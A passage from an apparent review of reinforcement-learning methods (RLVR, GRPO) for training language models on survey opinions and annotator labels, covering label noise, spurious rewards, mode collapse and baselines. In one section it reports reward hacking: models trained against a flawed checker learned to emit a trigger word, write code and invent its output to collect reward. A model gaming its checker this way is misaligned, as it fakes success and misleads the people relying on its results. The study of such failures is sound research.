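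Fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 Mini did worse than fine-tuning on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the answer had too little influence on training compared with the reasoning. Fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, and the answer was only a few tokens at the end of 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning. RLVR avoids this problem because its reward depends on the answer alone.

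RLVR also needed fewer labels. With Llama, it matched the other methods' accuracy using 10 to 20 percent of the training examples on Value Kaleidoscope and 25 to 30 percent on OpinionQA, or very roughly 20,000 to 30,000 examples in each case. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model trying each question 16 times. That takes a lot of computing, and they estimate that repeating their experiments would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on A100 chips. It may still be worthwhile for opinion data, because computing is often easier to buy than careful human answers.

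The OpinionQA test set has 9,000 examples but only about 150 different questions, because each question appears with about 60 different groups. The significance test treats the examples as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. It is also unclear how much the models learned about the groups, since different groups often have the same most common answer. Running the trained model without naming the group would help test this by showing how far its accuracy falls.

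RLVR alone beat fine-tuning here, whereas GRPO alone usually lost to it in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues. One likely reason is the amount of data. Another is that the prompt here names the group. A language model already has a good deal of information about what liberals tend to think, so some of its early answers will be correct, and GRPO can reinforce them. The prompt used by Berdoz and colleagues gave only a nationality, so their models lacked this early advantage.

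### Moral frameworks and hateful memes

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, applied the same approach to moral judgments. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to resolve dilemmas according to one of three moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. They started from 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each one with the action that each theory would recommend. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian answer is to kill him, and the other two answers are to refuse. These answers are a language model's opinions about moral theories, and many philosophers would dispute some of them.

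The reward was +3 for choosing the action in the key, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear decision. The model also earned 0.3 for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2. An and Du trained on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed and tested on 50 others, with a prompt that mentioned no theory.

They measured success with an alignment score. If s is the rate at which the model chooses the actions that a theory recommends, the score for that theory is

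exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ),

where the sum covers all three theories and τ is a constant that controls how much differences count. Training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and never improved.

The formula can make a moderate change in decisions look dramatic. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with the utilitarian key in 80 percent of dilemmas, and with each of the others in 40 percent, would have a utilitarian score of 0.96. An and Du also reported each model's best test score from any point in training, which favours lucky results. The deontological model reached its best score halfway through and then got worse. The test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training set, and Claude supplied the keys for both, although An and Du call the test "out-of-distribution".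 The experiment is good evidence that GRPO can shift a small model's choices in similar dilemmas, but weak evidence that the model learned a moral theory.

Content moderation is a more practical use of human judgments. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to explain a meme and then decide whether it was hateful, using annotators' labels as the correct answers. On the standard HatefulMemes collection, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO had a macro-F1 of 74.5, compared with 75.0 for the same model fine-tuned to give a verdict with no explanation. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 63.4 with GRPO and 71.9 with verdict-only fine-tuning. Both GRPO models had already been fine-tuned, so starting from a fine-tuned model does not guarantee that GRPO will score higher.

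Mei and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no reward gives too little guidance. They point out that human moderators don't learn from bare verdicts either, but study a policy manual that describes each kind of violation. They made three changes to imitate this:

- Fine-tuning with a policy manual in the prompt raised the score from 74.5 to 75.8.
- Starting GRPO with detailed labels, such as the type of attack and its target, before moving on to the yes-or-no question raised it to 78.4.
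- An extra reward for being confident when right and uncertain when wrong raised it to 81.1.

The final model beat fine-tuning by six points, but the best earlier system that gave only verdicts had already reached 80.2. The main benefit may therefore be the explanations. Human raters gave them an average helpfulness score of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for those of the ordinary GRPO model.

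Some developers use GRPO only on difficult cases. For *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a moderation model for text, images, video and audio, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept only training items that the fine-tuned model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This saves compute because GRPO learns about correctness only from items with mixed results. But annotators are also most likely to disagree on borderline items, so the selected items may have a larger share of doubtful labels.

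### Comparison with simple predictors

A trained model is useful for prediction only if it does better than simpler methods. The simplest baseline for Berdoz and colleagues' models is to always predict the answer a person gave most often in the training data. This baseline has a low macro-F1 because it never predicts the other options, but judging by the shares of each answer, it would be right about 61 percent of the time on the German data. GRPO alone did no better, reaching 60.6 percent with Llama and 53.2 percent with Qwen. Fine-tuning combined with GRPO was clearly more accurate than the baseline, at 71 to 75 percent.

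On the Swiss data, the same rule would be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 74 percent for the combination. But prompting worked nearly as well for the largest model, Magistral, which scored 71.4 percent when the prompt contained the candidate's other answers and 73.9 percent after both stages of training. Berdoz and colleagues did not include an even more obvious comparison, which is to predict that candidates will answer like most of their party colleagues. They had the answers of all the candidates and used them to map the political positions of their models.

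In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show how well simple methods can predict survey answers. They gave four language models the profiles of real survey respondents, including age, sex and education, and asked how each person had answered a question. They then made the same predictions with standard statistical methods and with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among people with similar profiles.

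On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the lookup table was right 58.9 percent of the time. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied it, and logistic regression reached 62.2 percent. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the lookup table scored 38.8 percent and the best language model 27.7 percent. Many of these questions use a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches hard, but the language models still did worse than the lookup table when Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses.

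The language models' answers systematically made people seem more typical of their groups than they are. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. This exaggeration was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

The comparison was uneven because the simple predictors were trained on data from half of the survey respondents, while the language models had no training on the surveys. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could change the result. A fair test would be to train a language model with RLVR on the same half of respondents.

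Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an exact-match reward on individual OpinionQA answers. The model predicted new respondents' answers correctly 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.4 percent for a baseline that ignored the respondent's profile and drew each answer at random in proportion to how often people had chosen it.

This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds. Suppose 60 percent of people choose one option, 30 percent another and 10 percent a third. Drawing answers at random in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 percent of the time, but always choosing the most popular option, whatever the profile, is right 60 percent of the time. That rule might well have beaten the trained model. Ma and colleagues do not report the accuracy of this rule or of a logistic regression.

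### New people and new questions

A model can do well on new respondents just by learning how people answered each training question. Predicting answers to a question nobody has asked before is harder, and also more useful because the researcher has no existing answers to look up. Ma and colleagues tested both. On 174 questions from the training set, RLVR raised accuracy on new respondents from 39.9 to 51.6 percent. On 65 new questions, it raised accuracy only from 51.5 to 53.5 percent, so most of the improvement was probably specific to the training questions.

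Zhang and colleagues found a much larger improvement on new OpinionQA questions, from 53.5 to 72.3 percent with Llama. Their target was easier, and they had roughly 1,300 training questions instead of 174. They also started from a raw base model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish with an answer in the required form rather than from learning about opinions.

Both experiments used only a single American survey panel. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled data from the area where people will use it. A developer who wants to simulate voters in another country, or Americans' views on a new issue, therefore has little evidence about how well the method would work.

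The German data from Berdoz and colleagues is a somewhat harder test because the training and test questions came from different questionnaires. Adding more training questions improved the predictions for every party except the FDP, a pro-business party. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that the FDP changed its positions between 2021 and 2025 as it lost voters. If so, some of the older labels were out of date, and the model was learning views that the party no longer held.

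## How much do wrong labels harm the training?

Some labels are mistaken, such as when a respondent ticked the wrong box or gave a hasty answer they would have withdrawn on reflection. If these mistakes are random, training usually still improves the model, but more slowly, and the model often ends up somewhat less accurate than it would with correct labels. Mistakes that follow a pattern can do much more damage. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can corrupt a correct answer key on purpose and measure the effect.

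### The reward gap

A check can reward a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or withhold the reward from a right one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass the check, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that fail it.

With an exact-match reward, a right answer therefore earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong answer earns FPR. The gap between them is

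J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a coin toss, and negative if the check rewards wrong answers more than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the gap unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. Right answers therefore have an average advantage J/σ higher than wrong ones. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

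dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if J is negative, the model unlearns what it knew. As long as J is positive, noise affects only the speed. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps to get to the same place.

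That result leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rad and colleagues show that, with the penalty, training settles at a point where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J puts this point closer to the reference model, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts.

### One label in five

If 20 percent of the stored answers to a set of Yes-or-No questions are the opposite of what the respondent meant, the respondent's real answer fails the check on that 20 percent of questions and the opposite answer passes. Both error rates are 0.2, so J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

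The earlier example had three Yes answers and five No answers in a group of eight. If the respondent meant Yes, a correct key gives each Yes an advantage of +1.29 and each No −0.77, and a flipped key reverses the signs. With 20 percent of keys flipped, the average advantage over many such questions is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 1.29 = +0.77 for a Yes and −0.46 for a No. Both are 60 percent of their values with correct keys, so training should need about 1.7 times as many steps.

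The same share of wrong labels does less harm when questions have more options. If 20 percent of labels are wrong on five-option questions, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong options, each wrong answer passes on only 5 percent of questions and J is 0.75. J falls to zero when 80 percent of labels are wrong, compared with 50 percent for two options.

### Experiments with random errors

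Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. Their checker ran each program on test cases, then flipped some verdicts at random. The table shows the model's accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8 percent.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
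|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training reversed direction at about the point the theory predicts. The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

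*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is often cited for finding that flipping up to 15 percent of a checker's verdicts does little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that this experiment drew new flips on each pass through the data, whereas faulty tests for code make persistent errors on particular tasks. With new flips, the checker may reject an answer on one pass and accept the same answer on the next. A mistaken survey answer used as the answer key is more like a faulty code test, because it produces the same wrong verdict every time.

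### The dispute over robustness

Two studies from 2026 used wrong keys that are closer to this case, and they came to different conclusions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer, usually in a set of 2,048 problems. With up to 30 percent wrong labels, most test results stayed close to those from clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent wrong labels, but Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when 50 percent or more of the labels were wrong.

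Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned earlier. Llama's training scores on mathematics rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests it was memorizing answers. Its reasoning often did not support its answers. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked reasoning. After this preparation, it improved even with 70 percent wrong labels, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

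J may explain how a model can learn from a key that is mostly wrong. In mathematics, a wrong answer passes only if it matches the wrong key, and models make many different mistakes. If a third of a model's wrong answers matched the wrong key, the false positive rate would be 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23, and J would be positive, at 0.07. On a Yes-or-No question, every wrong answer matches a wrong key, so J would be −0.4.

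Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some of the best-known evidence of robustness to wrong labels came from contaminated data. They checked 20 supposedly incorrect labels that earlier researchers had collected from the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that eight were correct. For some problems, the original key listed only one of several valid answers. In other cases, the checker failed to recognize the right answer in a different form.

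Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, automatic checks and manual inspection to remove the correct labels, which made up at least 16 percent of the set. They then trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a standard test, than a model trained on clean labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with 10 percent wrong labels lowered the score by about 1.5 points.

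Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions that annotators translated into database queries. They checked 600 of the translations by hand and corrected 372. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original translations than on the corrected ones. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to opinion data, because the errors came from human annotators rather than a researcher's script.

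The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A loss of 1.5 points is small enough to count as "close" to clean training, and both studies found serious losses at high noise levels. The contamination may also have affected Rahman and colleagues' results, because their wrong labels, too, were model answers that had failed a check against a single stored answer. If some of those labels were right, the models would look more robust to wrong labels than they are.

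### Gains from random rewards

The contaminated labels came from an experiment in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the improvement on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned the reward | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
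| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Contamination could explain some of the gain from incorrect labels, but not the gain from a coin toss, for which J is zero. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28 percent when they did not. Training on uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90 percent. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one step can change the probabilities, which can strengthen whatever the model already does often. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked such a useful tendency, mostly gained little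 from these rewards or got worse.

Other researchers suspect memorization. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a test that gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) conclude that training on meaningless rewards can lead Qwen models to produce answers they had already seen.

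Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of an OLMo model on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version was saved shortly before the model began a more specialized stage of pretraining, and the other shortly after. The later version rose from 13.5 percent to 80 percent in the best of 16 runs, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. The earlier version never finished above 9.5 percent. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't yet use reliably.

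For opinion data, a higher score after training does not prove that the model learned from the labels. It may have learned to finish its answers properly, or become more consistent in giving opinions it had already picked up in pretraining. Researchers could check this by training a second model on the same questions with the answer keys shuffled. Only the difference between the two models' scores would be good evidence of learning from the labels.

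### Errors with a pattern

The theory behind J treats the error rates as fixed, but a model can change them by learning which answers the check wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added flaws to a correct arithmetic checker and used it to train Qwen and OLMo models. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A flaw that rejected right answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

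Flaws that made the checker accept wrong answers were more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent because the model learned to write code and then invent its output. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the initial error rate was low and J was high.

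### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know the two error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that the average comes out right. The adjusted reward is

(recorded reward − FPR) / J.

If 20 percent of labels are flipped, the correction changes a recorded 1 to 1.33 and a recorded 0 to −0.33. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this kind of correction to an AI judge's verdicts on whether an agent has completed its task.

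In GRPO, the correction has to come after the rewards are standardized, because standardizing them would otherwise cancel it. If the error rates are the same for every question, the correction mostly amounts to taking larger steps. It is more useful when some labels are known to be more reliable than others. If J is 0.9 for one group of respondents and 0.3 for another, dividing by J gives the second group three times the weight of the first. This makes up for the second group's weaker signal but also magnifies the random variation in it.

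The method assumes that the error rates are known and that, within each group, mistakes are equally likely on every question. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for one version with real checkers. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on mathematics data with half the labels wrong. They supplied the true error rates, but the correction brought no consistent improvement. Their wrong labels depended on the question, which breaks the second assumption.

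### Filtering, relabelling and buying labels

Filtering removes doubtful labels before they can do harm. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to match their own most common answers, without a human answer key. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, but excluding the questions on which the most common answer was wrong kept it stable. Identifying those questions required the true answers, which a developer with noisy labels lacks. Zhu and Kang tried two algorithms that drop questions on which all the sampled answers earn the same reward. With half the labels wrong, neither did consistently better than ordinary GRPO.

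Relabelling replaces a suspect label with the model's own answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that a wrong label misleads GRPO only if the model sometimes gives that answer. If it never does, the label only wastes a question. They also found that early in training, models improved on wrongly labelled questions almost as fast as on correctly labelled ones, because skills learned from the correct labels carried over.

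Their method therefore replaces a label when one answer has been the model's most common over time and is becoming more common. They tested it on Qwen3-4B with 800 mathematics problems, half of which had wrong labels that the model would never produce. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 36.1 to 44.9 percent. With wrong labels that the model did produce, the average gain across noise levels was 3.9 points. The method assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, and that learning from some questions helps with the rest.

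Wang and colleagues instead buy true labels for up to 20 percent of the questions. One small classifier estimates whether the model's most common answer is right, and another estimates how much a true label would change the advantages. They buy labels for the questions where the expected change is largest. In tests with Qwen3 models, choosing questions by the actual size of this change prevented collapse, while random selection did not. The approach requires that a true label exists and that somebody can supply it.

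### What carries over to opinion data

None of these experiments used opinion data, so any conclusion about it is an inference. The formula for J should still apply, because it depends only on how often right and wrong answers earn a reward. Researchers can estimate J without an error-free answer key, from the same repeated interviews used to estimate the accuracy ceiling. If everyone's answers are equally unstable, J = √(2a − 1), where a is the rate of agreement between interviews, and Converse's figures give about 0.55, well above zero. If some people instead have firm opinions and the rest answer at random, J is 1 for the first group, and the others have no settled answer for the model to learn.

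The tolerance for wrong labels found in mathematics probably doesn't extend to opinion surveys. Survey questions have few options, so the model will often give the answer that a wrong label marks as correct and be rewarded for it. Correct labels may also do less to offset the wrong ones. Learning to solve some algebra problems helps a model solve others, but a person's view on taxes may reveal little about their view on immigration. A model could also memorize the wrong labels if it has only a few dozen training questions per person, as in Berdoz and colleagues' Swiss and American experiments.

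Correlated errors are a bigger worry. For example, a set of 100 Yes-or-No questions might have 80 with clear wording and 20 with a confusing double negative. If 10 percent of the answers to the clear questions and 60 percent of the answers to the confusing questions are wrong, the overall error rate is 20 percent and J is 0.6. But J is 0.8 for the clear questions and −0.2 for the confusing ones, so a model that can recognize a double negative will learn to give the wrong answer to those questions.

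Errors can also vary by group. In the online survey with the supposed submarine operators, careless answers were presumably more common among respondents who said they were young. If the prompt includes the respondent's age, a model could learn these answers as young people's opinions. If careless respondents tend to tick the first option, the model could earn extra reward by choosing it too.

The remedies also become riskier, because filtering or relabelling based on the model's usual answer will tend to remove unusual opinions along with mistakes. If a conservative supports higher taxes, for example, relabelling might replace that true answer with a stereotype. Getting a true label would mean asking the same person again, which is possible with a standing panel but not with most old surveys, and the second answer may be no more considered than the first.

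Developers could measure part of the problem by flipping a further 20 percent of the keys at random, retraining, and measuring how much accuracy falls on untouched test questions. This would show how sensitive the model is to random mistakes, but it would not reveal correlated ones, because the test answers usually come from the same survey. If respondents misread double negatives in both the training and test questions, a model that learned to answer them backwards would still score well. Zhu and Kang avoided this problem by testing on a version of BIRD in which other people had corrected 161 of 498 items. For a survey, the nearest equivalent would be to ask some of the respondents the test questions again in clearer words.

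## What does an exact-match reward teach when people disagree?

Suppose 60 percent of respondents answer A to a question and 40 percent answer B. Nobody has made a mistake, and each person would give the same answer again next month. The prompt contains only the question, so the training data pairs one prompt with two conflicting answer keys. An exact-match reward then teaches the model to answer A every time.

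### Why the most common answer wins

Let q be the probability that the model says A. An A matches the key in 60 percent of cases and a B in 40 percent, so the average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

| How the model answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always B | 0.40 |
| A or B by coin toss | 0.50 |
| A 60 percent of the time, like the respondents | 0.52 |
| Always A | 0.60 |

The average reward rises with q, so it is highest at q = 1, when the model always says A. A narrower majority makes the slope gentler but doesn't change the best policy. With a 51–49 split, the average reward is 0.49 + 0.02q, which is still highest at q = 1.

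The same holds for questions with more than two options. On the Pew question about AI in daily life, a model that always answered "more concerned than excited" would match 52 percent of respondents, while one that copied the answer distribution would match about 42 percent. This concentration on one answer is called mode collapse.

An exact-match reward treats a dissenting opinion the same way as a mistake. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. If everyone preferred A but 40 percent ticked B by mistake, the program would receive the same prompts and answer keys, and J, the gap in average reward between the two answers, would still be 0.2. Developers want the model to ignore mistakes, but when people actually disagree, the same process removes the considered view of 40 percent of them.

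Supervised fine-tuning on these labels has a different result. It maximizes the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each recorded answer,

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.6. Ruling out B would be extremely costly, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares two ways of training a classifier to match annotators' disagreement: giving it the whole distribution or single labels drawn from it. Both aim at the annotators' split. With an exact-match reward, labels drawn from the same split lead to the majority answer.

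### What GRPO's scaling changes

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't protect the minority answer. In the earlier group of three Yes and five No answers, each Yes had an advantage of +1.29 if the respondent said Yes and −1.29 if the respondent said No. If 60 percent of respondents say Yes, the average advantage is +0.26 for each Yes and −0.15 for each No. Training therefore pushes the model towards Yes, even though it currently answers No more often.

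Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the scaling does in general. If t is the probability of a correct answer, GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1 approximately maximizes

h(t) = 2 arcsin √t,

which rises whenever t does. For the 60–40 question, the average over both keys is 0.6h(q) + 0.4h(1 − q), and its slope is

0.2 / √(q(1 − q)).

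Without the scaling, the slope would be 0.2. The slope is positive with or without scaling for every q between 0 and 1, so the scaling changes the speed but not the direction. It has the most effect near the end: it multiplies the slope by 2 when q is 0.5 and by about 10 when q is 0.99. In a simple two-answer model with the same learning rate, scaling reduces the number of steps needed to go from 50 to 99 percent A by a factor of about 5.5.

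With three or more options, the result can also depend on the size of the group. If people's answers split 40, 30 and 30 percent, a model trained with extremely large groups would give the top answer 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. With groups of eight, the model ends up giving only the top answer.

Davis and Recht also analysed a simpler algorithm that fine-tunes the model on its sampled answers that pass the check. This algorithm approximately maximizes log t, so on the 60–40 question the model would end up answering A close to 60 percent of the time. The collapse therefore depends on both the reward and how the algorithm uses it.

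Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that more exploration would not prevent a model from collapsing onto one answer. When training maximizes the average reward, the size of an answer's update depends on how often the model already gives that answer, so the most common answer tends to become more common. If 45 percent of people choose A, 45 percent B and 10 percent C, the model's initial preference between A and B can determine which one it ends up favoring, even though both are equally good. In a grid task with several equally good outcomes, a model trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one of them. Sinha and colleagues propose rescaling the reward to counteract this.

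A model that has nearly collapsed to one answer has little chance to recover. If it answers A 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of eight answers contain only A, and the model learns nothing from them. In the other groups, a lone B gets an advantage of +2.65 if the label comes from the 40 percent of respondents who chose B, and −2.65 if it comes from the 60 percent who chose A.

*JURY-RL* (2026) describes a harsher version of this process, in which the model earns reward for matching its own most common answer. There are no dissenting human labels to reward a rare answer, and the penalty for giving one grows without limit as the model's answers become more uniform.

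### How the starting model softens the collapse

The calculation so far leaves out GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a reward with this penalty. The probability of each answer is proportional to

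(starting probability) × exp(average reward / β).

On the 60–40 question, the average rewards for A and B differ by 0.2, so training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/β). If the model starts at 50 percent A and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, and the model ends at 7.4/8.4, or 88 percent A. The table gives the final share of A for other weights and splits, all starting from 50 percent A.

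| Penalty weight β | People split 52–48 | People split 60–40 | People split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 0.04 | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

With a penalty weight of 0.5, the model comes close to copying each split, but only if it starts at 50 percent A. A model that starts at 20 percent A would end at only 27 percent on the 60–40 question. A penalty this heavy also holds back learning when everyone agrees. On a question that everyone answers with A, a model that starts at 50 percent would reach only 88 percent.

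*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exponential in the formula turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If two answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the starting model, whatever the penalty weight. A model that starts out strongly favouring one side of an evenly split question would therefore keep favouring it.

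GRPO's penalty differs slightly from the usual one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive the policies GRPO produces for questions with two answers. Applying their conditions to the 60–40 question, with an even start and a penalty weight of 0.1, gives 81 percent A for groups of two, about 90 percent for groups of eight and 95 percent for very large groups. The usual formula's 88 percent is a reasonable guide. They note that a widely used software library had a default weight of 0.04, at which the reward may largely determine the outcome.

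*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any penalty above zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability, so the collapse is never complete. Rad and colleagues find something similar in their model of noisy rewards, but add that a weak penalty can leave the policy extremely close to complete collapse. In practice, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand will rarely appear in a simulated survey.

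These formulas assume that the model can represent any distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real language models cannot, and that this makes collapse more likely. If the model cannot represent the ideal mixture and the penalty is small, training will produce a narrow policy that reliably earns the reward rather than a varied one that sometimes fails. This prediction is qualitative and gives no estimate of how large the effect would be on opinion data.

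### What changes when the prompt names a person or group

Naming the respondent's group in the prompt lets the model give different answers for different groups. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 90 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second choose A over B. Overall, 60 percent choose A, so if the prompt doesn't name the group, the best policy is to always answer A, which earns an average reward of 0.6. If the prompt names the group, the best policy is to answer A for the first and B for the second, which raises the average reward to 0.8.

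The result is still a poor simulation of the population. The model's answers split 50–50 instead of 60–40, and the gap between the groups grows from 60 percentage points to 100 because the dissenters within each group have disappeared. On the gun question that Ma and colleagues examined, full collapse would almost certainly widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans from 39 points to 100.

Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model for matching each group's most common answer. Rewarding exact matches to individual respondents' answers leads to much the same policy, with noisier training, so keeping every respondent's answer in the training data doesn't preserve the disagreement in the model's answers.

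Naming the individual can fix more of the problem if people differ in consistent ways. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) studied a dataset in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Item difficulty alone could not explain the disagreement, much of which came from individual annotators' stable tendencies. The paper recommends modelling individual annotators in such cases. If a model can use the fact that one annotator reads sentences strictly and another loosely, it can give a single answer for each and still preserve the difference between them.

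*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, describes a system called Jury Learning, which predicts the votes of individual annotators and lets the developer decide who sits on the jury. The result can show a split even if each juror's predicted vote is definite, although the developer's choice of jurors affects the split.

Individual annotators' labels are hard to predict, however. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, entrants had to predict the label that each annotator had given. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted Qwen3-32B to do this without training it on the data. For irony in social media posts, the model was wrong 43 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for always predicting each annotator's most frequent label. The model also did worse than this rule on sarcasm, but better on the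 two other datasets.

Even a perfect description of a person doesn't determine their answer, because Zaller and Feldman found that the same person can answer the same question differently from one interview to the next. If someone would say A in 60 percent of interviews, the original calculation applies to that one person, and the model learns to predict A for them every time.

### Reasoning models and disagreement

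Some reasoning models handle disagreement badly even without training on opinion labels. Ni and colleagues tested 60 prompting setups in a study of hate speech, emotions and chatbot replies. The setups combined five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with three ways of reasoning, two ways of expressing a prediction, and prompts with and without worked examples.

The first measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement, which shows whether a model can distinguish divisive items from easy ones. The second was the average distance between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who chose a label. If 40 percent of annotators called a post hateful and the model predicted 10 percent, the distance would be 30 percentage points.

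On randomly selected items, RLVR models had the smaller distance in 62 percent of comparisons with RLHF models built on the same base, but the better correlation in only 40 percent. The 18 percent win rate mentioned earlier was for distance on divisive items, where between a third and a half of the annotators dissented. Making the models reason for longer rarely helped.

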